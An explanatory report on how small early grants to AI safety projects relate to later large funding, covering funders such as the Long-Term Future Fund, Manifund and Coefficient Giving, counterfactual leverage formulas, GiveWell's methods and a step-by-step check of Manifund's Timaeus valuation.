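# Small early grants to AI safety projects and the larger funding that follows them

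## The funders, the grants and the claim

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Outside the AI companies, philanthropists pay for much of it. Some grants cover one researcher's salary for a few months, while others give tens of millions of dollars to an organisation with a staff and a track record. A few projects have gone from small grants to large ones within three years, and funders who make small grants cite these projects when they ask donors for support. They argue that a dollar given early is worth many given later. Whether that is true depends on what the early grants caused, which is much harder to establish than how much money followed.

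### What a first grant pays for

A seed grant, or first grant, is a small grant that a project receives before it has results or other substantial funders. At that point the project is often one person with a plan. *December 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on half a year of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, describes several people at or near this stage. A recent physics graduate received $4,800 for three months' work on how fast AI capabilities might take off. Someone writing under a pseudonym received $14,125, also for three months, to build a tool that shows what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers with a track record received more for six months' salary, $50,000 in one case and $90,000 in another. At the top of the range, a new summer fellowship that paired scholars from other disciplines with AI safety mentors received $305,000. The 34 grantees, some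 of whom worked on biosecurity or voting reform instead of AI safety, received a little over $60,000 each on average.

The evaluators had little to judge except the applicants. For the physics graduate, they cited a good degree and some private study of AI. For the fellowship, they cited the mentors who had signed up. They worried that the participants might not stay in the field afterwards, and funded the fellowship partly to find out whether they would.

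In January 2024, a PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 through the online grant platform Manifund. They spent it on consultants, who helped write about 3,600 questions that test AI models for hazardous knowledge.

### The small early funders

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that housed it, counts more than 820 grants since then, worth just under $35 million in total and a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund is now closing. Its outgoing head explains in *Closing the LTFF* that he and his colleagues think their other work matters more, and that the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals or for-profit companies, often created legal trouble for the parent charity. He adds that other grantmakers now run high-volume programmes.

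EA Funds has set up a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new team and about $1 million in initial funding. It expects most grants to be below $150,000 and few to exceed $300,000. Giving What We Can, which assesses charitable funds for donors, says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it will not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when judging the new one. Most of the old fund's remaining money will go out through *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in 2026 to let several funders split the cost of a grant. He expects $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with recommendations due in late October.

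The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, from $15,950 to about $2.0 million per recipient. Many of the recipients were already well established. The fund's Speculation Grants are closer to seed grants. A trusted individual can approve one months before the main round ends. According to the fund, most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, compared with six to eight months for a full round. Many of the Speculation Grants listed for 2025 were between $10,000 and $50,000. Some of the fund's larger awards include matching pledges, which recipients collect only if other donors also give. These pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 total.

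Manifund works through regrantors, people who receive a budget from a donor or platform and award grants on their own judgement. When the programme launched in 2023, Manifund gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each and expected the programme to suit people seeking $1,000 to $200,000. Most grants have been near the bottom of that range. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public ledger, records 146 grants worth $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle, which ran to the middle of 2026. Half of them were for $6,000 or less, and some paid only for a trip to a conference. Four reached $100,000, but three of those went to Forethought and Apart Research, which already had a body of work, so a small funder's total can include larger grants to established groups as well as seed grants.

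Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that backs the founders of new AI safety and security organisations, belongs in the same group.

### The large later funders

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its recent grants include $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, and $68 million over three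 years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI.

This growth makes it harder to credit a project's later funding to a single early grant. Coefficient Giving's yearly commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, so a project that started in 2023 and was still running in 2026 could apply to a funder that was giving far more, regardless of who had paid for its first six months.

Coefficient Giving is sometimes the first funder. It says it now wants to "bet big from the start" where it is confident, and it recently approved an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, so some founders may never need a small first grant.

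The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give money in the field, compares Coefficient Giving with the other philanthropic funders. The table uses Coefficient Giving's own figures for its row and the digest's for the rest.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety money, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation and adviser to donors | $351M | over $1B |
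| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, also an investor | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform for shared grants | $0 | $20M |
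| Manifund | Grant platform, regranting included | $6M | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants, now closing | $3M | none given |

Many of these numbers are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double the amount it moved in the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, because funders give to one another. The proportions are still clear enough. The funders that specialise in small grants handle a few million dollars a year in a field where one foundation now commits a billion.

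Later money comes from governments, AI companies and investors as well as philanthropy. Governments pay through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which employs researchers and supports outside work. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the backers of a joint research fund. Investors have begun to buy into safety companies. Manifund estimates that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive scheming, raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. Any estimate of what a first grant achieved should treat investment separately, because investors expect a profit and might otherwise have put their money into a company with nothing to do with safety.

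### The money that may be coming

Much larger sums may come from the wealth of the AI companies. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion in May 2026. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has matched donations by its employees. According to EA Funds, Ransohoff estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. The estimate covers every cause, though she expects much of the early money to be spent on making the transition to advanced AI go well.

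Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety, or when. The employees and founders hold much of their wealth in shares they cannot easily sell until their companies go public. *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* calls the whole estimate speculative, because donors may not honour pledges they made before a stock market listing, or may put the money in donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that in earlier waves of new wealth the rich gave away perhaps 1% to 1.5% a year, whereas Ransohoff assumes around 10%, but thinks Ransohoff could also be far too low. The visible sums for 2026 are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the OpenAI Foundation plans to give $1 billion across all its causes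 this year, and guesses that a quarter of it will go to AI safety.

The forecast matters because the small funders now base their case on it. EA Funds argues that the field has too few organisations to absorb a large inflow, that organisations take time to grow, and that every large grant to an established group depends on the small grant that got the group started. EA Funds makes this argument while raising money for its new fund, but Coefficient Giving reasons similarly about the time organisations need, in a document that doesn't ask for donations. If the money arrives on schedule, fundable projects will be scarce and a grant that creates one will be valuable. If it arrives late or not at all, new projects will compete with old ones for existing budgets.

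### The claim in four parts

In its plain form, the claim is that a small grant at the start of a project brings in much larger sums later, and that a donor therefore does more good with it than with an equal gift to an established organisation. Manifund, in its appeal for its 2026 programme, says of one 2023 grant of $143,000, to the research group Timaeus, that it alone would more than repay everything its regrantors have ever spent. A claim like this contains four others, and someone could accept any of them while doubting the next:

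1. Larger money came to the project.
2. The first grant helped cause it to come.
3. The money does more good there than where it would otherwise have gone.
4. The cases that the funder cites are typical of its grants.

In October 2023 a Manifund regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Robert Long, a specialist in AI consciousness who would otherwise have been applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. That money is follow-on funding, all the money a project receives from others after its seed grant, whether or not the grant led to it. The follow-on ratio is follow-on funding divided by the seed grant, and for Long's grant it is more than 270. Later money from the same donor does not count. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives a project a Speculation Grant and later recommends a larger sum from Tallinn's money, the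 larger sum is excluded because Tallinn funded both.

The follow-on ratio does not measure how much of the later funding the grant caused. That depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the regrantor had not paid. The leverage of a grant is the follow-on funding that would not have come without it, per dollar granted. If Long would have founded Eleos anyway and raised all but $200,000 of the same money, the leverage would be about 28. If he would have raised all of it, the leverage would be zero, even though the ratio would still be above 270. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", which is evidence that it mattered to him at the time but not a measure of how much later funding depended on it.

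A high ratio can go with low leverage for two common reasons. One is selection, in which the funder picked a project that would have done well anyway. The other is funging, in which a grant displaces money that another funder would have given to the same project, freeing that money for something else. But a first grant can also bring in later money in several ways. It may act as certification, signaling the project's quality regardless of what the money buys. It may pay for a proof of concept, early work that shows later funders whether an idea works. Or it may keep someone in the field until larger funders start looking for projects. To separate these effects from selection, economists often use a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff, who should otherwise be alike.

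Even when an early grant does attract larger funding, that money may only be diverted from other projects. Coefficient Giving says it turns down many good proposals, and a grant to a new organisation could come at the expense of one of those. But it also says that staff time, not money, is the main limit on its work, and that it will keep expanding while it finds projects worth backing. A first grant that produces such a project may therefore lead Coefficient Giving to spend money it would otherwise have held for some years. How much an early grant adds to total funding depends heavily on which of these happens, and funders rarely discuss this in their appeals.

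Manifund writes that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because it expects a few large successes to make up for many disappointments. EA Funds says that most of its new fund's grants will return little or nothing. This is acceptable in principle, and venture investors work the same way, but the successes have to be weighed against the cost of every grant, including the ones nobody writes about. Manifund does compare its Timaeus grant, which it values at $7.6 million, with the $5.2 million budget of its whole regranting programme. Because that one grant accounts for so much of the total, the case for the programme depends on the reasoning about that grant.

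## Working out how much later money a first grant caused

Manifund's valuation of its Timaeus grant, like every claim of this kind, depends on a guess about what would have happened if nobody had made the grant. Donors can't avoid guessing, but they can split the guess into parts small enough to debate.

### The calculation

Call the seed grant S and the follow-on funding F. Let p1 be the probability that the follow-on funding arrives if the project receives the seed grant, and p0 the probability that it arrives if the project doesn't. The follow-on ratio uses neither probability:

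follow-on ratio = F / S

Leverage depends on the difference between them. Before anyone knows whether the later money will come, it is

expected leverage = (p1 − p0) × F / S

This still treats every later dollar as a clear gain, although most of the money would have had some other use. If a follow-on dollar would have done a fraction a as much good elsewhere as it does at the project, then

gain = (p1 − p0) × F × (1 − a)

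The gain is measured in dollars' worth of work at the project. If a is 0, the money would otherwise have done nothing useful. If a is 1, it would have done as much good elsewhere, so the gain is zero. If a is above 1, the seed grant has drawn money away from something better, so the gain is negative.

In an invented case, a donor considers giving $50,000 to a researcher who wants to start a small group. A large funder might later give the group $2 million. The donor estimates the chance of that at 30% with the seed grant and still 20% without it, because the researcher has some savings and has applied elsewhere. The large funder would otherwise spend the $2 million on projects about 80% as good.

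- The follow-on ratio, if the large grant comes, is 40.
- The expected leverage is 0.10 × 40, or 4.
- The gain is 0.10 × $2 million × 0.2, or $40,000. That is 80 cents per dollar of the seed grant.

The later money alone would not repay the grant, but the grant may still be a good one because the $50,000 also buys some months of research. The result depends heavily on both guesses. If p0 is 10% instead of 20%, the gain doubles to $80,000. If a is 0.4 instead of 0.8, it triples to $120,000, and the ratio is unchanged in both cases.

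The estimated leverage rises once a group has received the large grant. If a seed grant never deters a later funder, then of every 30 groups that succeed with one, 20 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the seed grant made the difference to a given success is one in three. This puts the leverage for a successful group at about 13, compared with the 4 that the donor expected beforehand. The two figures are consistent because seven in ten seed grants bring in nothing, which lowers the average across all grants to 4.

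A seed grant can change the size of the later funding as well as its likelihood. A group might raise $2 million with a year's results but only $500,000 with just a plan. In that case, p1 multiplies the $2 million and p0 multiplies the $500,000.

### What the later money would have done elsewhere

The fraction a depends mostly on who provides the follow-on funding. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* (abrahamrowe, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, compares two ways an adviser might redirect $1 million. The adviser could persuade a careful donor to move it from work that yields 95 units of good per dollar to work that yields 105, or persuade a conventional foundation to move it from something useless to something that yields 10. Each adds 10 million units, although the second project yields far less per dollar.

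By the same arithmetic, follow-on funding from outside AI safety often counts for more than an equal sum from inside it. If Coefficient Giving pays for a new group by turning down one that is nearly as good, then *a* is close to 1. If a government ministry pays with money that would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, a donor who cares about AI safety might set *a* much closer to 0.

There are objections to relying on this too heavily. abrahamrowe accepts that the best projects may differ so much in value that moving money between them matters a great deal, and that talented staff who join a mediocre project give up something better. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser who replied to the article, added that conventional donors rarely change course. If so, a low value of a comes with a small difference between p1 and p0.

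### How GiveWell counts other people's money

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends global health charities, has worked on this problem in public since 2011. Those charities often share costs with governments and drug companies, so GiveWell has to decide how to treat money that its own donors didn't give. Its staff compare the options using an imaginary charity that buys magic pills.

The charity spends $5,000 on the pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives, half as many per dollar as the pill programme.

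| Method | When GiveWell used it | Arithmetic | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone's costs in full | 2011 | $10,000 / 1,000 | $10 |
| Discount the government's costs by half | 2014 to 2016 | $7,500 / 1,000 | $7.50 |
| Count only the charity's costs, and subtract the lives that the government would have saved anyway | Since late 2017 | $5,000 / 750 | about $6.67 |

The last method matches the formula for the gain, with p1 = 1, p0 = 0 and a = 0.5. At the programme's overall rate of one life per $10, the charity's money saves 500 lives. The government's money would save another 500, but half of that good would have happened anyway, so the total gain is 750 lives.

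GiveWell began with full costs because they were simple and hard to manipulate. Over the years it added adjustments that seemed clearly right, such as halving the cost of teachers' time spent handing out deworming tablets. By the end of 2016 these adjustments had become hard to find and check, because some were included in the figures for cost per treatment. Under the new method, GiveWell made explicit judgements for every charity about how likely the charity was to change what others spent and what that money would otherwise have achieved. GiveWell also thought this method came closest to the charity's true counterfactual effect.

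A more extreme version of the pill example supports that view. Suppose the government's alternative would also have saved 1,000 lives. The charity has then achieved nothing, because the same number of people survive either way. Discounting costs in proportion would still make the charity look cost-effective, at $15 per life, because this method treats the loss as an added expense. Subtracting the lives the government would have saved leaves no benefit to divide the cost by.

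When GiveWell applied the new method to its recommended charities in 2017, the results differed by at most a factor of two from those it got by counting all costs equally. The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets, was marked down to 0.8x for displacing other funders. GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, stayed at 1x. Four deworming programmes ranged from 1.3x to 2x. The highest was the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, where governments and drug companies bore about 60% of the costs and would mostly have put the resources to less valuable uses.

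These numbers are far below a ratio of 40, let alone the 270 for Robert Long's grant. But the comparison is a little unfair to seed grants, because the charities mostly shared the running costs of established programmes, and GiveWell acknowledged that its model left out cases where a donor demonstrates a new idea and governments later adopt it. It used judgement for those cases, and in 2017 gave one new programme, No Lean Season, more money than the cost-effectiveness estimate alone would have justified.

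GiveWell's basic method has not changed since, but some of its inputs have. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) compares two places where the charity Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine. GiveWell put the chance that another large malaria funder would pay if GiveWell didn't at 20% in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. It valued the displaced money at about 14% of what the medicine achieves. On those figures, displacement removes about 17% of a grant's value in Sokoto and 56% in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rated the Sokoto programme at around 30 times the value of cash transfers and Togo's at around 11.

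When a reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) describes a grant for outside research on why other funders leave these gaps, and says GiveWell has had trouble finding out whether anyone else would fill them. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), GiveWell gave itself 5 out of 10 for its work on how its funding affects other funders. It had commissioned a $197,000 external review but postponed most of the remaining work after cuts in American aid.

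The 2017 adjustments are also partly out of date because they treated the alternative uses of government money as about 75% as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's programme. GiveWell now estimates that the programme is three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, and stopped using it as a benchmark in November 2025. The adjustments still give a rough sense of scale, but they are too outdated to copy into a new calculation.

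### Selection and the growth of the field

A funder who is good at spotting talent will often pick people whom others would have spotted too, so skill at selection raises both the follow-on ratio and p0. Suppose a funder makes ten seed grants of $50,000, and two recipients later raise $5 million each, which they would have raised without the grant. The follow-on ratio is 20 across the whole portfolio, failures included, but the leverage is zero. Counting the failures corrects for picking out successes afterwards, but not for the funder's skill at choosing recipients who would have raised money anyway.

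In 2011, GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* argued that donors should be more suspicious when the claimed leverage is very high. If another funder pays $9 for every $1 of yours, it probably wants the project enough to pay the last dollar too, in which case your gift only saves it money. GiveWell guessed that a donor has more real influence when the other funder pays less than the donor does. The argument concerns funders who pay at about the same time, so it is weaker for a seed grant made a year before the large funder has heard of the project. It applies in full if the large funder is already considering the project when the seed grant arrives.

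A regression discontinuity is the best test for selection. If the applicants a funder narrowly turned down raised almost as much as those it narrowly accepted, selection explains most of the ratio. Economists have run this test on government grants to start-ups. Few small funders publish enough about their rejections for outsiders to run it, but a funder could look up what the applicants it narrowly rejected did next.

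In a growing field, the ratio of later funding to seed funding can be high even if the seed funder chooses projects at random. A group that received a steady 0.1% of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments would have got $168,000 in 2024 and about $1 million in 2026, only because the total grew. One way to correct for this is to measure follow-on funding as a share of the field's money in each year. Another is to compare the project with others that started at the same time and did not receive the seed grant.

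Growth also raises p0, and it may lower a if the large funders run short of good projects. Rapid growth in the field can therefore make a given project less dependent on a seed grant, but it can also make each additional good project more valuable. Which effect is larger depends on whether the project would have survived without the grant until the new money arrived.

### Money that would have come later

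Sometimes a seed grant only brings forward money that would have come a year later anyway. This can be common. In *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016), GiveWell identified five large bed net distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation had discussed but not funded. Other funders eventually committed money to all five.

The delays averaged about 14 months but varied widely. In Nigeria, someone filled the gap within a couple of months. Senegal waited about six months, and Sierra Leone waited six to nine, which put its distribution in the middle of an Ebola outbreak. Togo waited at least 18 months. In Cameroon, the nets were about three years late, and an adviser to GiveWell thought the ageing of the old nets had probably contributed to a rise in malaria. GiveWell had not established that lack of money caused each delay, and five cases are few, but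 they show why it is too crude to ask only whether the money eventually came. Someone who did so would have put p0 at 100% and concluded that the foundation's grants changed nothing.

To value acceleration, count the months. Suppose the researcher in the invented example would have got the same $2 million without the seed grant, but six months later. The group spends $100,000 a month. If it will keep working until some fixed date, or for as long as funders support it, the seed grant adds six months of work, worth $600,000. The leverage is 12 instead of 40. With m for the months gained and r for monthly spending, the gain is

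gain from acceleration = m × r × (1 − a)

With a = 0.8, that comes to $120,000. The formula doesn't fit a group with a single job to finish, such as building one dataset. In that case, the seed grant delivers the same dataset six months sooner without adding any work or money, and the benefit depends on whether anyone needs the dataset during those six months.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) applies this reasoning to a real grant. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended $5 million for the health organisation PATH to help Ghana, Kenya and Malawi extend a malaria vaccine to new areas. It expected the grant to let these areas start in January 2023 instead of January 2024. The share of eligible children with three doses reached 69% in 2023 and 77% in 2024. GiveWell credited the grant only with the "wedge", the gap between actual coverage and the coverage it would have expected if the areas had started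 a year later.

The result depends on the assumed date of the later start. An official at Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, called January 2024 a conservative estimate of the earliest date. Officials at the World Health Organization thought a start in the last quarter of 2023 was possible. Starting in October 2023 would cut the year to nine months and reduce the benefit by about a quarter. GiveWell also regretted not speaking to anyone in the three countries before the grant or during the review.

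Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses a similar method in *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*. The model multiplies the chance of changing a funder's mind by the money at stake, the improvement in how it is spent, and the "years of counterfactual credit", meaning the time before the funder would have changed course anyway. Rethink Priorities warns against taking literally even a funder's own account of what would have happened otherwise. It also suggests that most changes may have come soon anyway, while a few might not have come for a decade or two.

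The few cases in which another funder would have taken years to step in can dominate the average. Suppose there is a 60% chance that another funder would have stepped in after six months, a 30% chance after 18 months, and a 10% chance after five years. The expected delay is 15 months, and the five-year case accounts for six of those months. A seed funder that wants to cause later money should therefore look for projects that others might overlook for years, even if most of its grants save only a few months.

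### When several funders claim the same money

The calculation so far covers only one early funder. Suppose three donors each give $20,000 to a group that needs the full $60,000 to open, and the group later raises $3 million that it could not have raised otherwise. Each donor can truthfully say that without its grant the group would not have opened or raised the $3 million, and each can report a leverage of 150. Anyone who adds up their reports will credit them with $9 million, but the group raised only $3 million, so the combined leverage of the early money is 50.

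It is a mistake to add the three reports' figures together, because each report compares the real world with one in which a different donor drops out and the other two stay. GiveWell gave the extreme example of a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give. Each donor could then claim leverage of 50 million to one.

Adding up each donor's leverage can also give too low a total. If either of two donors would have covered the whole seed grant alone, neither made a difference individually, so each has a leverage of zero, even though together they may have caused all the funding that followed.

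The error can also lead donors to make bad grants. Suppose a project needs $60,000 from each of two funders and will produce $100,000 worth of good. If each funder assumes the other will pay its share, each expects its own $60,000 to produce $100,000 of good, so both pay. Together they spend $120,000 for $100,000 of good. They would have avoided this by asking whether the whole project was worth its total cost.

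### Sharing out the credit

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, proposes a rule from cooperative game theory that always divides the total exactly. To find a party's Shapley value, imagine the parties joining one at a time, note how much the total rises when that party joins, and average the rise over every possible order. Parties that contribute equally get equal credit, and a party that adds nothing in any combination gets none. With two funders, A and B, and v for the value that a given set of funders produces, the rule is

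credit to A = ½ × [v(A alone) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B alone)]

In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) commits $1 million to bed nets, and the Gates Foundation responds by adding $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of bed nets, AMF alone produces $1 million, Gates alone produces $200,000, and the two together produce $1.4 million.

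The Against Malaria Foundation adds $1 million if it joins first and $1.2 million if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, $1.1 million. Gates adds $200,000 if it joins first and $400,000 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is $300,000. The two values sum to $1.4 million, which is what the funders achieved together. The ordinary counterfactual figures are $1.2 million and $400,000, which sum to $1.6 million, more than the funders achieved.

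Sempere thinks funders should go further and use Shapley values to choose what to fund. In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects that yield 10 each. The separate projects do more good in total (20 units), but comparing counterfactual impact favors the joint project, because each funder is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units. Shapley values give each of them 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

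The example is a weaker objection to counterfactual reasoning than it seems. Whether Alice and Bob are both funding the separate projects or both funding the joint one, neither can raise the total by switching alone. They are stuck because they need to switch together, and talking to each other would solve that without a new way of assigning credit.

Using Shapley values can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice's money will yield 15 units if she completes the project and 10 if she doesn't. A simple use of the Shapley rule still credits her with only 7.5 for completing it, which is less than 10, so she picks the worse option. Or suppose a donor can pay for a project that another funder is almost certain to cover anyway. Splitting the credit would reward the donor for money that changed almost nothing, even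 though the donor would have done better to fund a less valuable project that nobody else will fund.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Sempere imagines a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state where the government provides the vaccines. If the charity and the government are the only two parties, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for only about 45,000 for the same work. A seed funder would likewise have to decide whether to count the founder, the first employees and each of the later donors.

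Defenders of Shapley values reply that a careful user would treat money already committed as fixed. That resolves the example of Bob's payment, because once everyone else's choice is fixed, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. They also point out that large funders' decisions are rarely as fixed as they seem, since these funders deal with one another year after year and adjust their budgets to what others do. A donor deciding on a grant does better to include those reactions directly in p0 and a. If several early funders are still undecided, they can compare the expected gain from the whole project with its whole cost and agree on who pays what.

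## A claim checked step by step: Timaeus and the $160 million grant

Manifund has published the arithmetic behind its valuation of the Timaeus grant, and most of the sums are public, so outsiders can check it. Manifund has a stake in the valuation, because its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) appeals for $2 million to $5 million and puts the grant first in a list of successes.

### From a six-month study to Resolution

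In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund to spend six months testing a research idea. The idea, developmental interpretability, is to understand a neural network by studying how its internal structure forms during training. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the four, had first proposed the idea. The team had already run a conference on the underlying mathematics, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online.

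Four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, paid for the study in August. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, a review of past grants for Manifund, Richardson (2025) considers Hubinger's grant the ideal use of a regrantor because he knew things about the applicant that other donors didn't.

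The team announced Timaeus as an organisation in October 2023, and that autumn it received a larger grant through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The founders had hoped to raise $1 million to $5 million in the second quarter of 2024, but according to their second Manifund proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, they had raised $800,000 in all since October 2023. They asked for another $670,000 and got $80,680. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the group going.

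In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, who until then had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution a $160 million grant in July. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

The accounts differ on several amounts. The table compares the figures in Manifund's (2026) post valuing its grant with figures from the people who paid or received the money. The second set includes figures from Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the official list for that autumn's round, and from Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), a record from the foundation that pays for many of Coefficient Giving's grants.

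| When | Funder | Manifund's 2026 figure | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,000 | $143,200 (Richardson); $142,000 (Timaeus) |
| Autumn 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 | $426,000, plus $29,400 from Lightspeed Grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund); $500,000 (Richardson) |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million | $1,557,000 in two grants, January 2025 (Good Ventures) |
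| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $160 million | $108 million, plus $52 million on conditions (Resolution) |

Lightspeed Grants was a separate programme that also drew mainly on Jaan Tallinn's money, which explains the $455,000. The Good Ventures record may cover only the smaller of the two sums Manifund reports for 2025, but that wouldn't explain why the record lists two grants. Neither discrepancy affects Manifund's result, which uses only the 2023 and 2026 figures, but the conditions on the $160 million do affect it.

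### How Manifund gets 53x

Manifund asks what an early investor would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It answers in four steps:

1. Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million, which is $32 million.
2. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Dividing $32 million by that gives a return of 53x.
3. At 53x, the regrantors' $143,000 is now "worth" $7.6 million.
4. Manifund has regranted $5.2 million since it began, so this grant alone more than repays the whole programme.

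The arithmetic is right. It amounts to dividing the $32 million among the 2023 donors in proportion to what they gave. Manifund's regrantors gave 24% of that year's money, so they get 24% of the $32 million. Tallinn's two programmes get nearly all the rest, about $24 million.

The calculation therefore gives Manifund no extra credit for being first. It counts a dollar given in August the same as one given in the autumn, although a startup's first investors usually pay less for their shares than those who invest a few months later. In this respect the calculation is conservative. It also gives a much lower figure than the follow-on ratio, which would be above 220 even if the later money were only $32 million.

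The comparison with investment is misleading in a more basic way. An investor's return depends on what buyers will pay for the shares, and they pay because they expect profits. The $160 million is a cost, the amount Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend on Resolution's work. It shows that a well-informed funder expects a lot from Resolution, but nobody yet knows what the work will achieve.

### Changing the inputs

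Resolution receives the last $52 million only if it hires successfully and needs the computing power. Counting only the unconditional $108 million reduces Timaeus's 20% share to $21.6 million, the return to 36x, and the value of the first grant to about $5.15 million. That is just under the $5.2 million Manifund has regranted, so the claim that one grant repays the programme depends on money that Resolution may not get. Resolution also plans to pass on a small part of the $108 million to other groups.

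Manifund says it treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of "impact equity" every year. If that share is s, the organisation's implied value in a given year is the money raised that year divided by s. When Manifund divides the 2026 value by the 2023 value, s cancels out, so Manifund doesn't need to choose a number for it.

But an early investor's stake shrinks whenever a company issues new shares. The 2023 donors would have gone through three later rounds, in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so

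value of the first stake = $7.6 million × (1 − s)³

If s is 10%, the $7.6 million becomes about $5.6 million. At 20%, which is not unusual for a startup, it becomes $3.9 million. The grant stops covering the $5.2 million once s passes about 12%. Nobody sold shares in Timaeus, so there is no correct value of s, but anyone who describes grants in terms of investment returns has to allow for dilution.

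The 20% credit matters most. Resolution's launch post, written when the organization was still called Sequent, lists seven founders. Four came from Timaeus (Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi) and three from the UK AI Security Institute (Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau). Manifund starts by giving Timaeus roughly half the credit, then cuts that to 20% because Irving may deserve much of it.

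Counting founders would probably overstate Timaeus's contribution. Irving had led research teams at DeepMind and helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback. Resolution's research directors report to him. His team at the institute had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme. The launch post lists five research areas that interest the founders, and Timaeus's speciality falls within one of them.

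Crediting Timaeus with 20% amounts to assuming that Irving's team would have raised $128 million without it. If they would have raised $150 million, Timaeus added only about 6%. If neither team could have raised anything without the other, each would get half the credit under the Shapley rule. The launch post gives some reason to credit Timaeus with a substantial share. Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and argued that one large organisation would find this easier than several small ones. It also called the two teams' experience of working together one of the main reasons for the merger. But Irving might have found another group to merge with.

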